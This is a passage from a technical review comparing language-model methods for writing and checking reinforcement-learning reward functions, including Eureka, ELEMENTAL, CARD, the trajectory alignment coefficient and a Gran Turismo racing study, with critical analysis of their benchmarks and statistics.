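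Liu and colleagues gave Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF roughly equal numbers of training runs on 17 tasks, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model. MLREF had the highest average, beating the next best method by 25.2% on seven tasks and by 6.6% on ten harder, two-handed tasks. But Eureka came first on eight individual tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. MLREF's average lead comes from a few large wins, such as opening a cabinet 99.7% of the time against 39.7% for Eureka.

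*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) points out that all these methods treat the policy's input as given. Its system, LIMEN, has a language model write one program that computes the reward and another that converts the simulator's raw state into the policy's input. LIMEN trains policies on each pair of programs and uses the share of successful attempts to select which pairs to keep. In a grid task that requires placing one object beside another, searching over rewards alone led to 19% success, while searching over both programs led to 99%. On a harder task with several rooms, the figures were 1% and 85%. A good reward helps little when the policy can't easily infer the objects' relative positions from its input.

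The joint search is not always better than searching for rewards alone. When a robot arm had to follow a moving point, the joint search reached only 45%, compared with 70% for rewards alone, possibly because its policy inputs were needlessly complicated. On four of their five tasks, Jaswal and colleagues also sampled 30 pairs of programs without any feedback. Even the best of these pairs fell far short of the evolved ones, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that revising programs works better than sampling repeatedly.

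The more elaborate searches are less clearly worth the effort. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 of these methods into one framework, BIRD, and compares six of them with equal training budgets. REvolve, an evolutionary method, did best overall, and no other method was consistently ahead of the rest. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped. These included summarised feedback and showing the model the last four turns of the conversation, whereas Eureka shows only the last program.

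Extra rounds also brought less and less improvement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* argues that this happens because most of these programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients. If so, Eureka's later rounds use a language model and whole training runs to adjust coefficients by trial and error, while ELEMENTAL adjusts them with a numerical update.

### What selection by task return detects

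Training a policy on a reward program can reveal flaws that reading the program or running it on stored states can't. In one run of Eureka within BIRD, a robot arm had to press a button, and the language model wrote eight reward programs that all passed the checks for errors. The best led to 89% success and the worst to none. Policies trained on GRACE's first reward for the two-door task got stuck, so Eureka would also have given that reward a score near zero.

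Selecting reward code by task return also helps prevent one kind of reward hacking. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) have a language model write programs that give extra rewards to agents cooking together in the game Overcooked. An agent might collect these rewards by hoarding ingredients or repeating one easy step. Urgun and Gungor therefore select programs only by the game's own reward, not by how much extra reward the agents collect. A policy that hoards and never delivers a meal scores badly, so they don't select its program. They argue that this guards against reward hacking, and it does when the hack lowers the game's own reward.

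The test is noisy, however, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. The programs that won LIMEN's search on the moving-point task had a success rate of 67% over three training runs. When Jaswal and colleagues trained new policies on the same programs with ten random seeds, the rate was 45%. Eureka's search uses only one training run per program, which leaves even more room for luck, so Ma and colleagues did five new training runs on each final reward before reporting its score.

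### What it leaves out

These methods all depend on a success measure. The nine IsaacGym tasks and the 20 two-handed tasks come with one, usually a line of code, but someone with a new robot at home doesn't have one. Jaswal and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of LIMEN. Some later methods judge rollouts instead of using a success measure.

A success measure may not cover the whole task. The kettle task is meant to involve pouring water, but an attempt counts as successful when the spout is within 0.05 simulator units of the bucket. The 91% success rate therefore doesn't measure whether any water ended up in the bucket.

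Selection can also work against things that the measure omits. Suppose the coffee-carrying arm is scored by how quickly the cup arrives. A program that penalises being near the laptop makes the arm take the slower detour, so it loses to a program without the penalty. The search would therefore discard the penalty even if the language model had written a good one in the first round.

Ma and colleagues' own humanoid study is an example of this conflict. The task score is how far the humanoid advances at each step, so only speed counts. A person watched the trained robot and typed comments in place of the automatic summary, and GPT-4 wrote only one program per round. The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. After the person asked for running, the legs alternated but the torso stayed very low, like a duck walk. The next policy hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then dropped the earlier penalty for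 a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back.

Twenty students who had not worked on the project watched two videos in random order, one of the resulting robot and one of the best robot from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the robot shaped by comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. If Eureka had scored the two rewards by task return, it would have rejected the one most of the students preferred.

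The study compared only one pair of robots, and the students saw only videos, so it can't show how often speed and preference conflict. But it shows that the measure left out something people noticed at once. The published conversation also shows that a handful of short comments can be enough to correct a gait.

Newer methods have similar problems. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors watched rollouts and rated whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Nine of 67 policies trained on a set of humanoid tasks earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple hand-written controllers, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned comparable reward on walking and crawling tasks. In another task, a policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well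 but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters also found force hard to see on video, so a person watching might miss it too.

### Eureka against ELEMENTAL

Chen and colleagues ran Eureka and ELEMENTAL on the same nine IsaacGym tasks, using GPT-4o for both. The table gives the task return for the best of three runs, where higher is better, followed by the correlation between each method's reward and the ground-truth reward. The ground-truth reward is the expert-written one that comes with the simulator.

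| Task | Random policy | Ground-truth reward | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | Correlation, Eureka | Correlation, ELEMENTAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 25.42 | 260.14 | 215.91 | 233.92 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Ball balance | 87.39 | 461.90 | 454.18 | 464.40 | −0.53 | 0.85 |
| Quadcopter | −1.63 | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.30 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Cabinet | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Ant | 0.00 | 7.00 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
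| Humanoid | −0.04 | 5.07 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Anymal | −2.45 | −0.03 | −4.24 | −0.83 | −0.86 | 0.97 |
| Allegro hand | 0.00 | 23.70 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Shadow hand | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

ELEMENTAL had a higher return than Eureka on eight tasks, by 42.3% on average according to Chen and colleagues, and a lower return on the quadcopter. ELEMENTAL's reward also correlated better with the expert's on every task except the quadcopter and the Ant, where the two tied. Like the returns, these correlations come from the best of three runs, so a typical run may match the expert's reward less closely.

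About 80% of the code that GPT-4o wrote for ELEMENTAL ran in the first round, compared with less than half for Eureka. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that language models are better at writing features than complete rewards. But Eureka's code also has more ways to crash, because each function has to pick its inputs from the environment's variables and declare the right type for each, while ELEMENTAL's functions take a single array of numbers. ELEMENTAL took 168 minutes per task and Eureka took 68, mainly because ELEMENTAL needs extra rollouts to estimate feature totals for each weight update.

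### Was the comparison fair?

The 42.3% average gain is sensitive to the Shadow hand task. Eureka scored zero on that task because GPT-4o never produced a working program for it in six tries with different seeds. A percentage improvement over zero is undefined, and Chen and colleagues counted it as 100%. Without that task, the average gain is about 35%. The median gain over all nine tasks is 24%, which is the gain on the humanoid task.

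Even the expert's reward scored only 0.15 on the Shadow hand in this setup, while Ma and colleagues' example reached 9.29 in its first round with the older GPT-4. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Ma and colleagues report the best of ten checkpoints during training, while Chen and colleagues average the last 100 steps. Still, a training setup in which the expert's reward hardly works is a poor one for comparing two other rewards.

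A more serious problem is that Eureka seems to have run a smaller search than usual. The appendix lists three rounds of three programs for ELEMENTAL, or one program per round on the Shadow hand, with all other settings following Eureka's defaults. It doesn't give the number of programs Eureka wrote per round. The comparison of working code covers three rounds for both methods, so Eureka probably ran for three rounds instead of five. Eureka also finished 100 minutes sooner than ELEMENTAL, which trains at most nine feature sets. That seems unlikely for a full Eureka search, which trains up to 80 policies.

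The number of programs matters a lot when half of them crash. If each program has a 50% chance of crashing, all of them will crash one time in eight with three programs, but about once in 65,000 with 16.

The Anymal result is further evidence of this. Eureka's policy scored −4.24, worse than acting at random. A search that selects by task return should normally avoid such a result if it has many working programs to choose from. When Liu and colleagues ran the full five rounds of 16, Eureka scored −0.006 on the Anymal, 12.35 on the Ant and 17.11 on the Shadow hand. All three are well above ELEMENTAL's scores, but they aren't directly comparable because Liu and colleagues used a newer language model and trained the final policies for 20,000 epochs. Changing the language model alone can make a large difference. For example, MLREF's average score on three tasks fell to 41% of its original value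 when GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Still, these results make it doubtful that ELEMENTAL would beat a full Eureka search.

Small searches have become common when researchers use Eureka as a baseline. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra but gives its version of Eureka only two rounds of two programs. The stated reason is to match the training allowed to the other methods. That is fair as a test of efficiency, but it doesn't measure how well Eureka performs with the search it was designed to have.

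ELEMENTAL also had five demonstrations per task from trained policies, which Eureka lacked, while Eureka had the true task return to guide its search. A user is unlikely to have both demonstrations and the true return, so the choice of method may depend more on which is available than on the scores.

### Did the models remember the benchmarks?

IsaacGym's reward code is public, so a language model trained on it could reproduce a good reward from memory. Ma and colleagues considered this unlikely for GPT-4, because its training data ended in September 2021 and both of their benchmarks came out around then or later. They acknowledged that many of the IsaacGym tasks were already widely used in reinforcement learning, so GPT-4's training data could have included similar rewards from other simulators.

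GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so Chen and colleagues tested whether it was relying on memorized material by running both methods on their altered Ant tasks, including one that reverses the order of the numbers in the state. Each table cell gives the mean and standard deviation of the return over three runs.

| Version of the Ant task | Eureka | ELEMENTAL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.44 ± 2.45 | 6.80 ± 1.17 |
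| State in reverse order | 4.11 ± 2.07 | 7.40 ± 0.98 |
| Lighter gravity | 2.94 ± 2.53 | 4.35 ± 1.20 |
| Running backward | 3.51 ± 3.03 | 7.41 ± 1.25 |

Chen and colleagues report that ELEMENTAL did 41.3% better on the altered tasks and suggest that GPT-4o may have memorised the standard rewards. The 41.3% figure uses the best of three runs and includes the standard Ant task. The same calculation on the three altered tasks alone gives 47%.

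The evidence for memorisation is weak. Reversing the state should greatly lower the score of a model that reproduces memorised code, but Eureka's average fell only from 4.44 to 4.11, far less than the variation between runs. Under lighter gravity, both methods' scores fell by about a third, and Chen and colleagues expected some loss because the robot gets less grip. Running backward is the most suggestive case, since Eureka got worse and ELEMENTAL didn't. But ELEMENTAL presumably had demonstrations of an Ant running backward, which showed it the change directly, while Eureka had only the text.

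A model also doesn't need to remember much to write a sensible reward. The humanoid's code already computes how upright the robot is and how well it faces its target, in variables with readable names, so a model can propose both as features after reading the prompt. This helps both Eureka and ELEMENTAL, and it means the people who wrote the simulator had already done part of the work of choosing features.

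Memorisation is a bigger concern for recent results. The training data of models released in 2026 may include the benchmark rewards and years of papers that discuss them, including Eureka's appendix, which contains its winning rewards. Liu and colleagues used these benchmarks. Jaswal and colleagues designed new tasks for LIMEN, so memorisation is less likely to explain their results.

### Does a low correlation mean a bad reward?

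Chen and colleagues treat a high correlation with the expert's reward as a sign that a method found the right objective, but Ma and colleagues count low correlation in Eureka's favor when its rewards lead to higher task returns than the experts'. Many of Eureka's rewards did so despite correlating only weakly with the experts', and in a few cases Eureka did much better even though the correlation was negative. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, which Ma and colleagues attribute to experts' rewards being further from ideal on those tasks, leaving more room for a reward that is both different and better.

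The disagreement is partly about names. Chen and colleagues use "ground truth" for an expert-written reward from the simulator, while Ma and colleagues call the same kind of reward "human" and try to outperform it. If ELEMENTAL's demonstrations came from policies trained on that reward, a reward fitted to the demonstrations should resemble it. A high correlation between the two rewards would then show that the fitting worked, but not that the expert's reward was right.

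A low correlation can also be harmless. The standard measure of correlation is based on how closely two rewards follow a straight-line relationship, so it can be well below 1 even when both rank every state in the same order, if one rises steadily and the other rises sharply near success. In one of Eureka's cabinet rewards, for example, the term for the drawer grows from 1 when the drawer is shut to about 2,400 at the point that counts as open.

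Ma and colleagues present a Shadow Hand reward whose correlation with the expert's is −0.26 as an example of a design that goes against human intuition, but it looks more like a bug. The code compares the object's orientation with the target using a number d, which is 1 or −1 when the object is on target and 0 when it is half a turn away. It calculates the error as the smaller of d and 1 − d, and gives a reward of exp(−0.5 × error). The error is 0 at both d = 1 and d = 0, so the reward is the same on target as half a turn away. At d = −1, which is also on target, the error is −1 and the reward is even higher. The policy trained with this reward still scored better than the one trained with the expert's, perhaps because moving towards d = −1 leads to the right orientation.

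Chen and colleagues' results support neither reading consistently. On the Anymal, Eureka's reward had a correlation of −0.86 with the expert's and produced a policy worse than random, so it was plainly bad. On ball balancing, the correlation was −0.53, but the policy's return was 454, close to the expert's 462. Correlation with an expert's reward therefore doesn't show which reward is better, and task return shows this only for the behaviour that the task measures.

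| Approach | What it needs | What it optimises | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, MLREF and LIMEN | A success measure and many training runs | Task return | Anything the success measure omits |
| Eureka with human comments | A person who watches each new policy | That person's opinion of the behaviour | Whatever the person can't see or doesn't mention |
| ELEMENTAL | Good demonstrations | The match between the policy's feature totals and the demonstrator's | Quantities that no feature measures, and ways to do better than the demonstrator |

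## Checking reward code against rollouts when no task return is available

Eureka's search needs a score for every policy it trains, but many tasks have no such score. For example, people can recognise good sportsmanship in a video of a car race, but a formula for it would be about as hard to write as the reward itself. People can still collect rollouts and sort them into successes and failures, or pick the better of two. A new reward program should give the better rollouts more reward. Checking this takes seconds because the computer only runs the program on stored states, and a program that fails doesn't need a training run.

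PROF does something similar with recorded data, but ranks an expert's trajectory first. The next two tests work without an expert.

### Successes should earn more than failures

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, use an order test in a system called CARD. GPT-4 writes one reward program, CARD trains a policy on it, and the simulator labels each of 100 rollouts as a success or a failure. GPT-4 then revises the program. Before CARD trains on the revision, every successful rollout must earn more reward per step than every failed one:

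lowest average reward per step among successes > highest average reward per step among failures

If the revision fails, CARD skips the training. GPT-4 receives the share of comparisons that were correct, with one success and one failure as examples, and revises the program again. In practice, a program passes if more than 80% of the comparisons are correct, which is a looser rule than the definition.

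The test uses average reward per step because episodes often end when the robot succeeds, so successful episodes tend to be short. Suppose a successful episode has a total reward of 12 over 20 steps and a failed one has 40 over 100 steps. The failed episode has the higher total, but the successful one averages 0.6 per step against 0.4, so this pair passes.

But training maximises total reward, so with these numbers an agent that could choose between the two rollouts would do better to fail slowly. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, doesn't necessarily fix this. Sun and colleagues used a discount of about 1% per step for half of their tasks. At that rate, the failure's discounted total is still about 25 and the success's about 11, if each rollout earns its reward evenly. The order test can therefore pass a reward that encourages the robot to put off finishing.

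In one published example, an arm has to lift a cube by 20 centimetres. The first policy learned to grasp the cube but not to lift it. GPT-4 quadrupled the penalty for distance between the gripper and the cube, and made the lifting reward grow with height. The revised program failed the order test because a rollout labelled as a success averaged a reward of −1.64 per step, lower than the −0.17 for a failure. GPT-4's explanation was that the penalties were too harsh. It halved the penalties for distance and for large movements, multiplied the lifting reward by five, and left the grasping reward unchanged.

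The total reward for the rollout labelled a success then went from −170.08 to −85.04, exactly half. That can happen only if the rollout earned nothing for grasping or lifting, since the code change halved neither term. The arm apparently never held or raised the cube, so either the label was wrong or the published numbers are only illustrative. GPT-4 nevertheless described the rollout as earning its lifting reward in the last steps. A wrong label can evidently lead the model to try to fix a reward that wasn't at fault.

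On 12 simulated arm tasks, CARD matched or beat Eureka using about 14,000 tokens per task to Eureka's 663,000. Most of the reduction comes from requesting one program at a time, which took three model calls instead of 96. The order test saves training runs, but with two rounds of revision it could skip at most one per task, so the experiments show little about how much training it would save in a longer search.

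The test's feedback may matter more than the computation it saves. On a door-unlocking task, GPT-4's first revision achieved nothing. Given the test's feedback, it then added a large bonus for finishing, and the success rate rose sharply. But a large bonus is also the easiest way to pass the test. A big enough bonus ranks every success above every failure regardless of the other reward terms, so the test can't reveal mistakes in those terms. CARD also needs a yes-or-no success label for every rollout, which the simulator supplied here.

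### Counting agreements with a person

Where nobody can define success, a person may still be able to say which of two rollouts is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such preferences into a score for a reward function, which they call the trajectory alignment coefficient. When there are no ties, it is

σ = (agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)

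A reward that agrees with the person on 8 of 10 pairs scores (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Full agreement gives 1, guessing gives about 0, and reversing every preference gives −1. The full formula, Kendall's tau-b, is a standard rank correlation that also adjusts for ties.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. A reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, while most people would do the opposite. The reward gets the other five of the six possible comparisons right and scores 0.67. That seems fairly high for a reward that ranks crashing one time in ten above not driving. The example shows a weakness of the coefficient, which counts every disagreement equally.

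The coefficient depends only on how each reward ranks the rollouts, so two rewards that rank them identically score 1 against each other. The correlations used for Eureka and ELEMENTAL can be below 1 even when the rankings match. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with the ones built into three simulated control tasks.

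It also ignores the kind of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Such shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is a measure of progress and γ is the discount factor. When these additions are discounted and summed over a long trajectory, the intermediate Φ terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The returns of trajectories with the same starting state all change by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

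The score reflects only the behavior in the rollouts. If they all come from one competent policy, the score can't show whether the reward function also rewards absurd behavior that the policy never produces. Muslimani and colleagues therefore took rollouts from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test environment, scores from 12 rollouts correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

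A user study then tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a four-by-four grid containing food and water, where an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible but can't eat while thirsty. They saw videos of 12 rollouts ranked by an expert and repeatedly chose one of two reward functions. With only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. Their mental workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long on average, though that difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time an expert would need to rank the rollouts.

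However, the researchers generated the ranking from the task's own measure, not from a human expert's judgments, and they used the same measure to determine which reward function was the right choice. The coefficient was therefore based on noise-free preferences that already contained the answer.

A second study comes closer to real use. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Every participant could see how much reward their weights gave to both clips in a pair, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final weights from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with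 20% for the other five. The groups are small and the standard errors are close to 20 points, but the result suggests that one summary number can help even people who already have the information behind it. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it didn't save much work.

### Learning to race from a sentence

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) put the coefficient inside a search like Eureka's. (Eureka's lead author is a different Ma.) They train a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from one sentence, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and compare it with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver with a reward function that experts and game designers refined by hand over time.

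Each round of the search has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the sentence and a commented list of the game's variables, and writes ten reward programs. Each is a weighted sum of several terms, and GPT-4o chooses the weights too.
2. A filter computes each program's alignment coefficient on the preferences from earlier rounds and keeps the best five.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one driver on each of the five, for a fifth of the normal training time. Full training takes about ten days.
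4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares the five drivers in all ten possible pairs. A statistical model turns its choices into a ranking, and the ten preferences join the stored set.
5. A person watches the top driver and writes a comment. GPT-4o receives the comment in the next round, along with the driver's reward program and a summary of its training.

The comparison in the fourth step covers the first lap or three minutes, whichever is shorter. Software cuts the recordings into 15-second clips. GPT-4.1 receives a clip from each driver, with the game's numerical data for each frame, and describes and compares the two. A language model then reads all the descriptions and must pick a winner. Ma and colleagues found it important to show the clips side by side, because GPT-4.1 then only has to get the difference between the drivers right.

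The filter scores each clip by its average reward per step, as in CARD, because the clips vary in length. Averaging loses the guarantee about shaping, since the Φ terms no longer cancel to the same amount in every clip.

Each run lasts four rounds, followed by full training of a driver with the winning reward. Ma and colleagues did ten runs of this system and ten of each of two simpler ones. One simpler system writes a single program per round and relies on the person's comments, as the earlier method Text2Reward does. The other keeps the ten programs, the filter and the judge, but replaces the person's comment with a language model's description of the driver. A final driver counts as valid if it spends no more time in contact with other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers.

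| | Ten programs, human comments | One program, human comments | Ten programs, no human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a valid final driver | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Runs that finished ahead of GT Sophy on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Beating GT Sophy in three of ten runs is impressive, given that the search started from a sentence. But the human comments seem to account for most of the clean driving. Eight of ten runs produced a valid driver with comments and no search, while three did with the full search and no comments. The search may have helped too, since with both, all ten runs produced a valid driver and three beat GT Sophy, compared with eight and one for comments alone. But ten runs per system are too few to be sure of differences that small.

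The comparison is also a little unfair to the version without a person. Its prompt required the language model to stay objective and not say whether the behaviour was good or bad, so GPT-4o received a neutral description of the driver instead of criticism. A person can also point out that all five drivers are bad, which a judge that only picks the best one can't do.

### How good was the judge?

To check GPT-4.1's choices, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of drivers from ten of the rounds. The people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, which is about the most agreement one could expect from a model. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74.1% of the time. This fell to 71.5% when it received only the numerical data and 63.0% when it received only the video. Guessing would give 50%.

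The judge got most of its accuracy from the game's numbers, and adding video raised it by less than three points. The people had only video. A racing game records every collision and every tyre that leaves the track, but a robot in a kitchen has no such record of its mistakes, so a judge there might do no better than 63%.

All the drivers in this test came from runs with human comments. In the runs without human comments, the drivers tended to diverge in quality from round to round, and nobody measured how well the judge agreed with people in those runs.

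### Too few preferences for the filter

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the filter had kept the right programs. They pooled the 400 preferences from all ten runs, drew smaller sets at random, and computed every trained reward's coefficient on each set. They then checked whether the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the driver the judge preferred. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only when the sets contained about 100 preferences.

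No run came near that number. Each collected ten preferences per round, or 40 in total. The last ten arrived after the filter had made its final selection, so it had no preferences to use in the first round and at most 30 in the fourth. Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter probably did little for their results. If so, the search mostly trained five programs picked almost at random from ten.

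A rough calculation shows why small sets fail. Suppose one reward would agree with the judge on 70% of all possible pairs and another on 60%. With ten preferences, chance moves each reward's share by around 15 points, so the better reward comes out ahead only about two times in three. With 100, it comes out ahead more than nine times in ten. This assumes the preferences are independent, but the real ones overlap because each round's ten pairs involve only five drivers. The figure of 100 may also be optimistic, because the researchers drew the small sets from the same 400 preferences they used to measure accuracy.

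This is consistent with the result from the hunger-and-thirst grid, where 12 rollouts were enough. Twelve ranked rollouts give 66 pairs, the ranking had no noise, and the researchers tested only whether the small set gave a similar score to a large one. The Gran Turismo filter had to predict how a driver would behave after training, which is harder. Even a large set of preferences can't make that prediction reliable. If a new reward contains a loophole that no stored driver has used, the coefficient can't detect it, and training may produce a driver that exploits it. CARD's order test has the same limit.

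A filter like this would be more useful in a longer search or for someone who already has preferences from earlier. About thirty comparisons are better used to choose among trained policies, as the judge does.

### The weights looked worse than the features

Ma and colleagues also found that good and bad generated rewards seemed to differ mainly in how they weighted their terms. They took the best reward GPT-4o had written, which trained a driver that beat GT Sophy, and measured how closely the other generated rewards correlated with it over a varied set of races. When they kept each program's terms and adjusted only the weights to raise the correlation, the average rose to nearly 1.0.

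The programs therefore had almost the same terms but weighted them differently. In an inventory of 200 programs, all had terms for making progress, avoiding collisions and staying on the track, 91% had a term for smooth driving, and 59% had one for clean overtaking. GPT-4o could almost always list what matters in a race, but the weights it chose varied in quality, and nothing in the system tuned them numerically. This fits the view of language models that ELEMENTAL is based on.

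Correcting the weights in a bad reward may not be enough to train a good driver. Ma and colleagues corrected the weights in the final rewards of two poor runs. One driver improved. The other finished in better positions but collided more, and it did not match the driver trained on the best reward, although its reward was almost perfectly correlated with the best one.

Correlation over whole races can hide such a difference. Progress changes the reward at every step, while collisions are rare, so two rewards can agree at nearly every step and still differ on crashes. A correlation near 1.0 after tuning is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any program with a sensible progress term might get close.

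Comparing generated rewards with one another also can't reveal a feature that all of them lack. Tuning the weights brought them closer to GT Sophy's hand-written reward too, but a clear gap remained. That reward includes a penalty based on an estimate of which driver caused a collision, which is subtler than penalising contact. The study suggests that the weights are the weaker part of the generated rewards, but it tested this on two rewards, and the tuning needed a good reward to copy, which a designer would not have.

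Preferences could take the place of that good reward. Muslimani and colleagues followed their Lunar Lander study with a way of fitting weights directly to the alignment coefficient. The coefficient itself can't guide small adjustments, because it changes only when a pair flips from disagreement to agreement. They replace it with a smooth version:

average over pairs of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two rollouts, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α controls how sharply the function switches between −1 and 1. If the reward strongly favors the rollout the person did not prefer, the pair lies on the flat part of the curve and hardly affects the weights. Under the usual loss for learning from preferences, such pairs still have a large effect on the weights, even when the label is a mistake or no weights could satisfy it.

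In Gran Turismo 7, the method fitted the weight on progress to 1,429 preferences for faster laps. The fitted weight was 7.0, compared with 1.0 in the default reward and 0.5 when fitted with the usual loss. Average lap times were 270.7 seconds with the method's weight, 276.0 with the default and 277.7 with the usual loss. On Lunar Lander, the method fitted all eight weights to 148 human preferences. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents with weights that people had tuned using the coefficient. Agents with the default reward landed on the pad 100% of the time.

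People wrote the features in all these tests, and the Gran Turismo tests adjusted only one or two weights. The tests don't show that the method would repair GPT-4o's rewards, but the method addresses the part that seemed weakest. It also needs many more preferences than the 40 collected in a Gran Turismo run.

### Models that write the success measure or watch the video

A language model can also write the missing success measure as code. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) does this with a system called LEARN-Opt. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, reads a description of the robot and its task, proposes a measurement, and writes a program that computes it from rollouts and ranks the policies. LEARN-Opt creates three of these programs, which vote on the best reward in each round.

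On five simulated robot tasks, the best of ten LEARN-Opt runs was comparable to or better than the best of ten Eureka runs, although Eureka had a human-written success measure. (This Eureka search used eight programs per round, half the usual number.) But the average LEARN-Opt run did worse than the simulator's own reward on all five tasks when policies were retrained with new random seeds. For the Ant robot, the average speed was 5.30 with LEARN-Opt, 5.55 with Eureka and 7.04 with the simulator's reward.

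Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result. But they identified the best run with a human-written measure, which LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary. Without such a measure, a user with ten rewards would have no reliable way to tell which was good.

When LEARN-Opt used the human-written measures instead of its own, the Ant's average speed rose to 7.01 and the standard deviation across runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. So the reward-writing part worked well on this task, and the model's own measures made LEARN-Opt unreliable. Asking each analyser for more measurements made its choice of the best reward match the human-written measure's choice less often.

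*MoVLR*, a system for controlling simulated bodies with muscles, revises its reward using criticism of video instead of a measure of task performance. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a human model with 700 muscle-tendon units. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, watches each new motion, chooses between it and the best so far, lists what looks wrong, and suggests reward terms to add or reweight. A separate coding model then edits the reward program. A fast planning algorithm controls the body, so testing a reward takes five or six minutes and doesn't require a long training run.

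The human model walked farther with these rewards than with those from an adapted Eureka, which received text summaries of the motion, or from a version whose critic saw only four still frames. Soedarmadji and colleagues write in their conclusion that the method also outperformed human-designed rewards, but in their results section it scored slightly below them on walking. They scored walking by distance covered, so the comparison doesn't show whether the critic made the gait more natural, which is the main thing a critic could judge by watching that distance doesn't measure.

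### When the same kind of model proposes and judges

In these systems, a language model writes the reward, and another copy or a closely related model judges whether it worked. Even though the models are similar, the judge can catch the writer's mistakes because it has evidence that the writer lacked. GPT-4o could not predict that a reward would teach its driver to cut corners, but a judge can detect from the race data that the car left the track. Comparing two drivers is also easier than writing a formula for good driving, and a model can make hundreds of comparisons that a person would find tedious.

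When Soedarmadji and colleagues had one vision-language model both criticise the video and write the code, it often produced invalid programs and failed to improve the motion. The model they used was probably too weak at coding, and a stronger one might manage both tasks.

Shared mistakes are harder to fix. If a model leaves out a penalty because it overlooks the laptop, a similar model checking the rollout may overlook it too. Extra judges help only if their mistakes differ. By majority vote, three judges who are each right 74% of the time would be right about 83% of the time if their errors were independent, but still only 74% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. LEARN-Opt's three analysers all come from the same model, so voting protects it against an occasional odd measurement but not against a shared misunderstanding.

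Using models from different companies may not avoid shared biases. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had four vision-language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate the look of a simulated humanoid's gait from rendered clips. All four gave higher scores to jerkier motion (correlations of 0.49 to 0.82, averaging 0.66), and they ranked the clips in largely the same order. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models associate large limb movements with confident walking and smooth, small ones with stiffness.

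The prompt asked about knee use, symmetry and balance, but not smoothness, so the models did not fail at the task they were given. But a designer who wanted a smooth gait and trusted the models' overall scores would have selected the wrong policies, and checking with another company's model would usually have confirmed the choice. Joint acceleration computed from the simulator's state would have exposed the problem, but the designer would have had to think of measuring it.

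## Reward terms that a model scores from text or images

A model can judge whether a cloth looks folded or whether an answer to a medical question is helpful. Nobody can write a short formula for either, whereas joint acceleration takes one line of code to compute. To turn the model's judgement into a reward feature, the designer sends the model each rollout with an instruction such as "rate the helpfulness of this answer from 1 to 10". When the agent is itself a language model, a rollout is one answer to one question. The model returns a number, which the designer can include in a weighted sum, just like the distance to a laptop.

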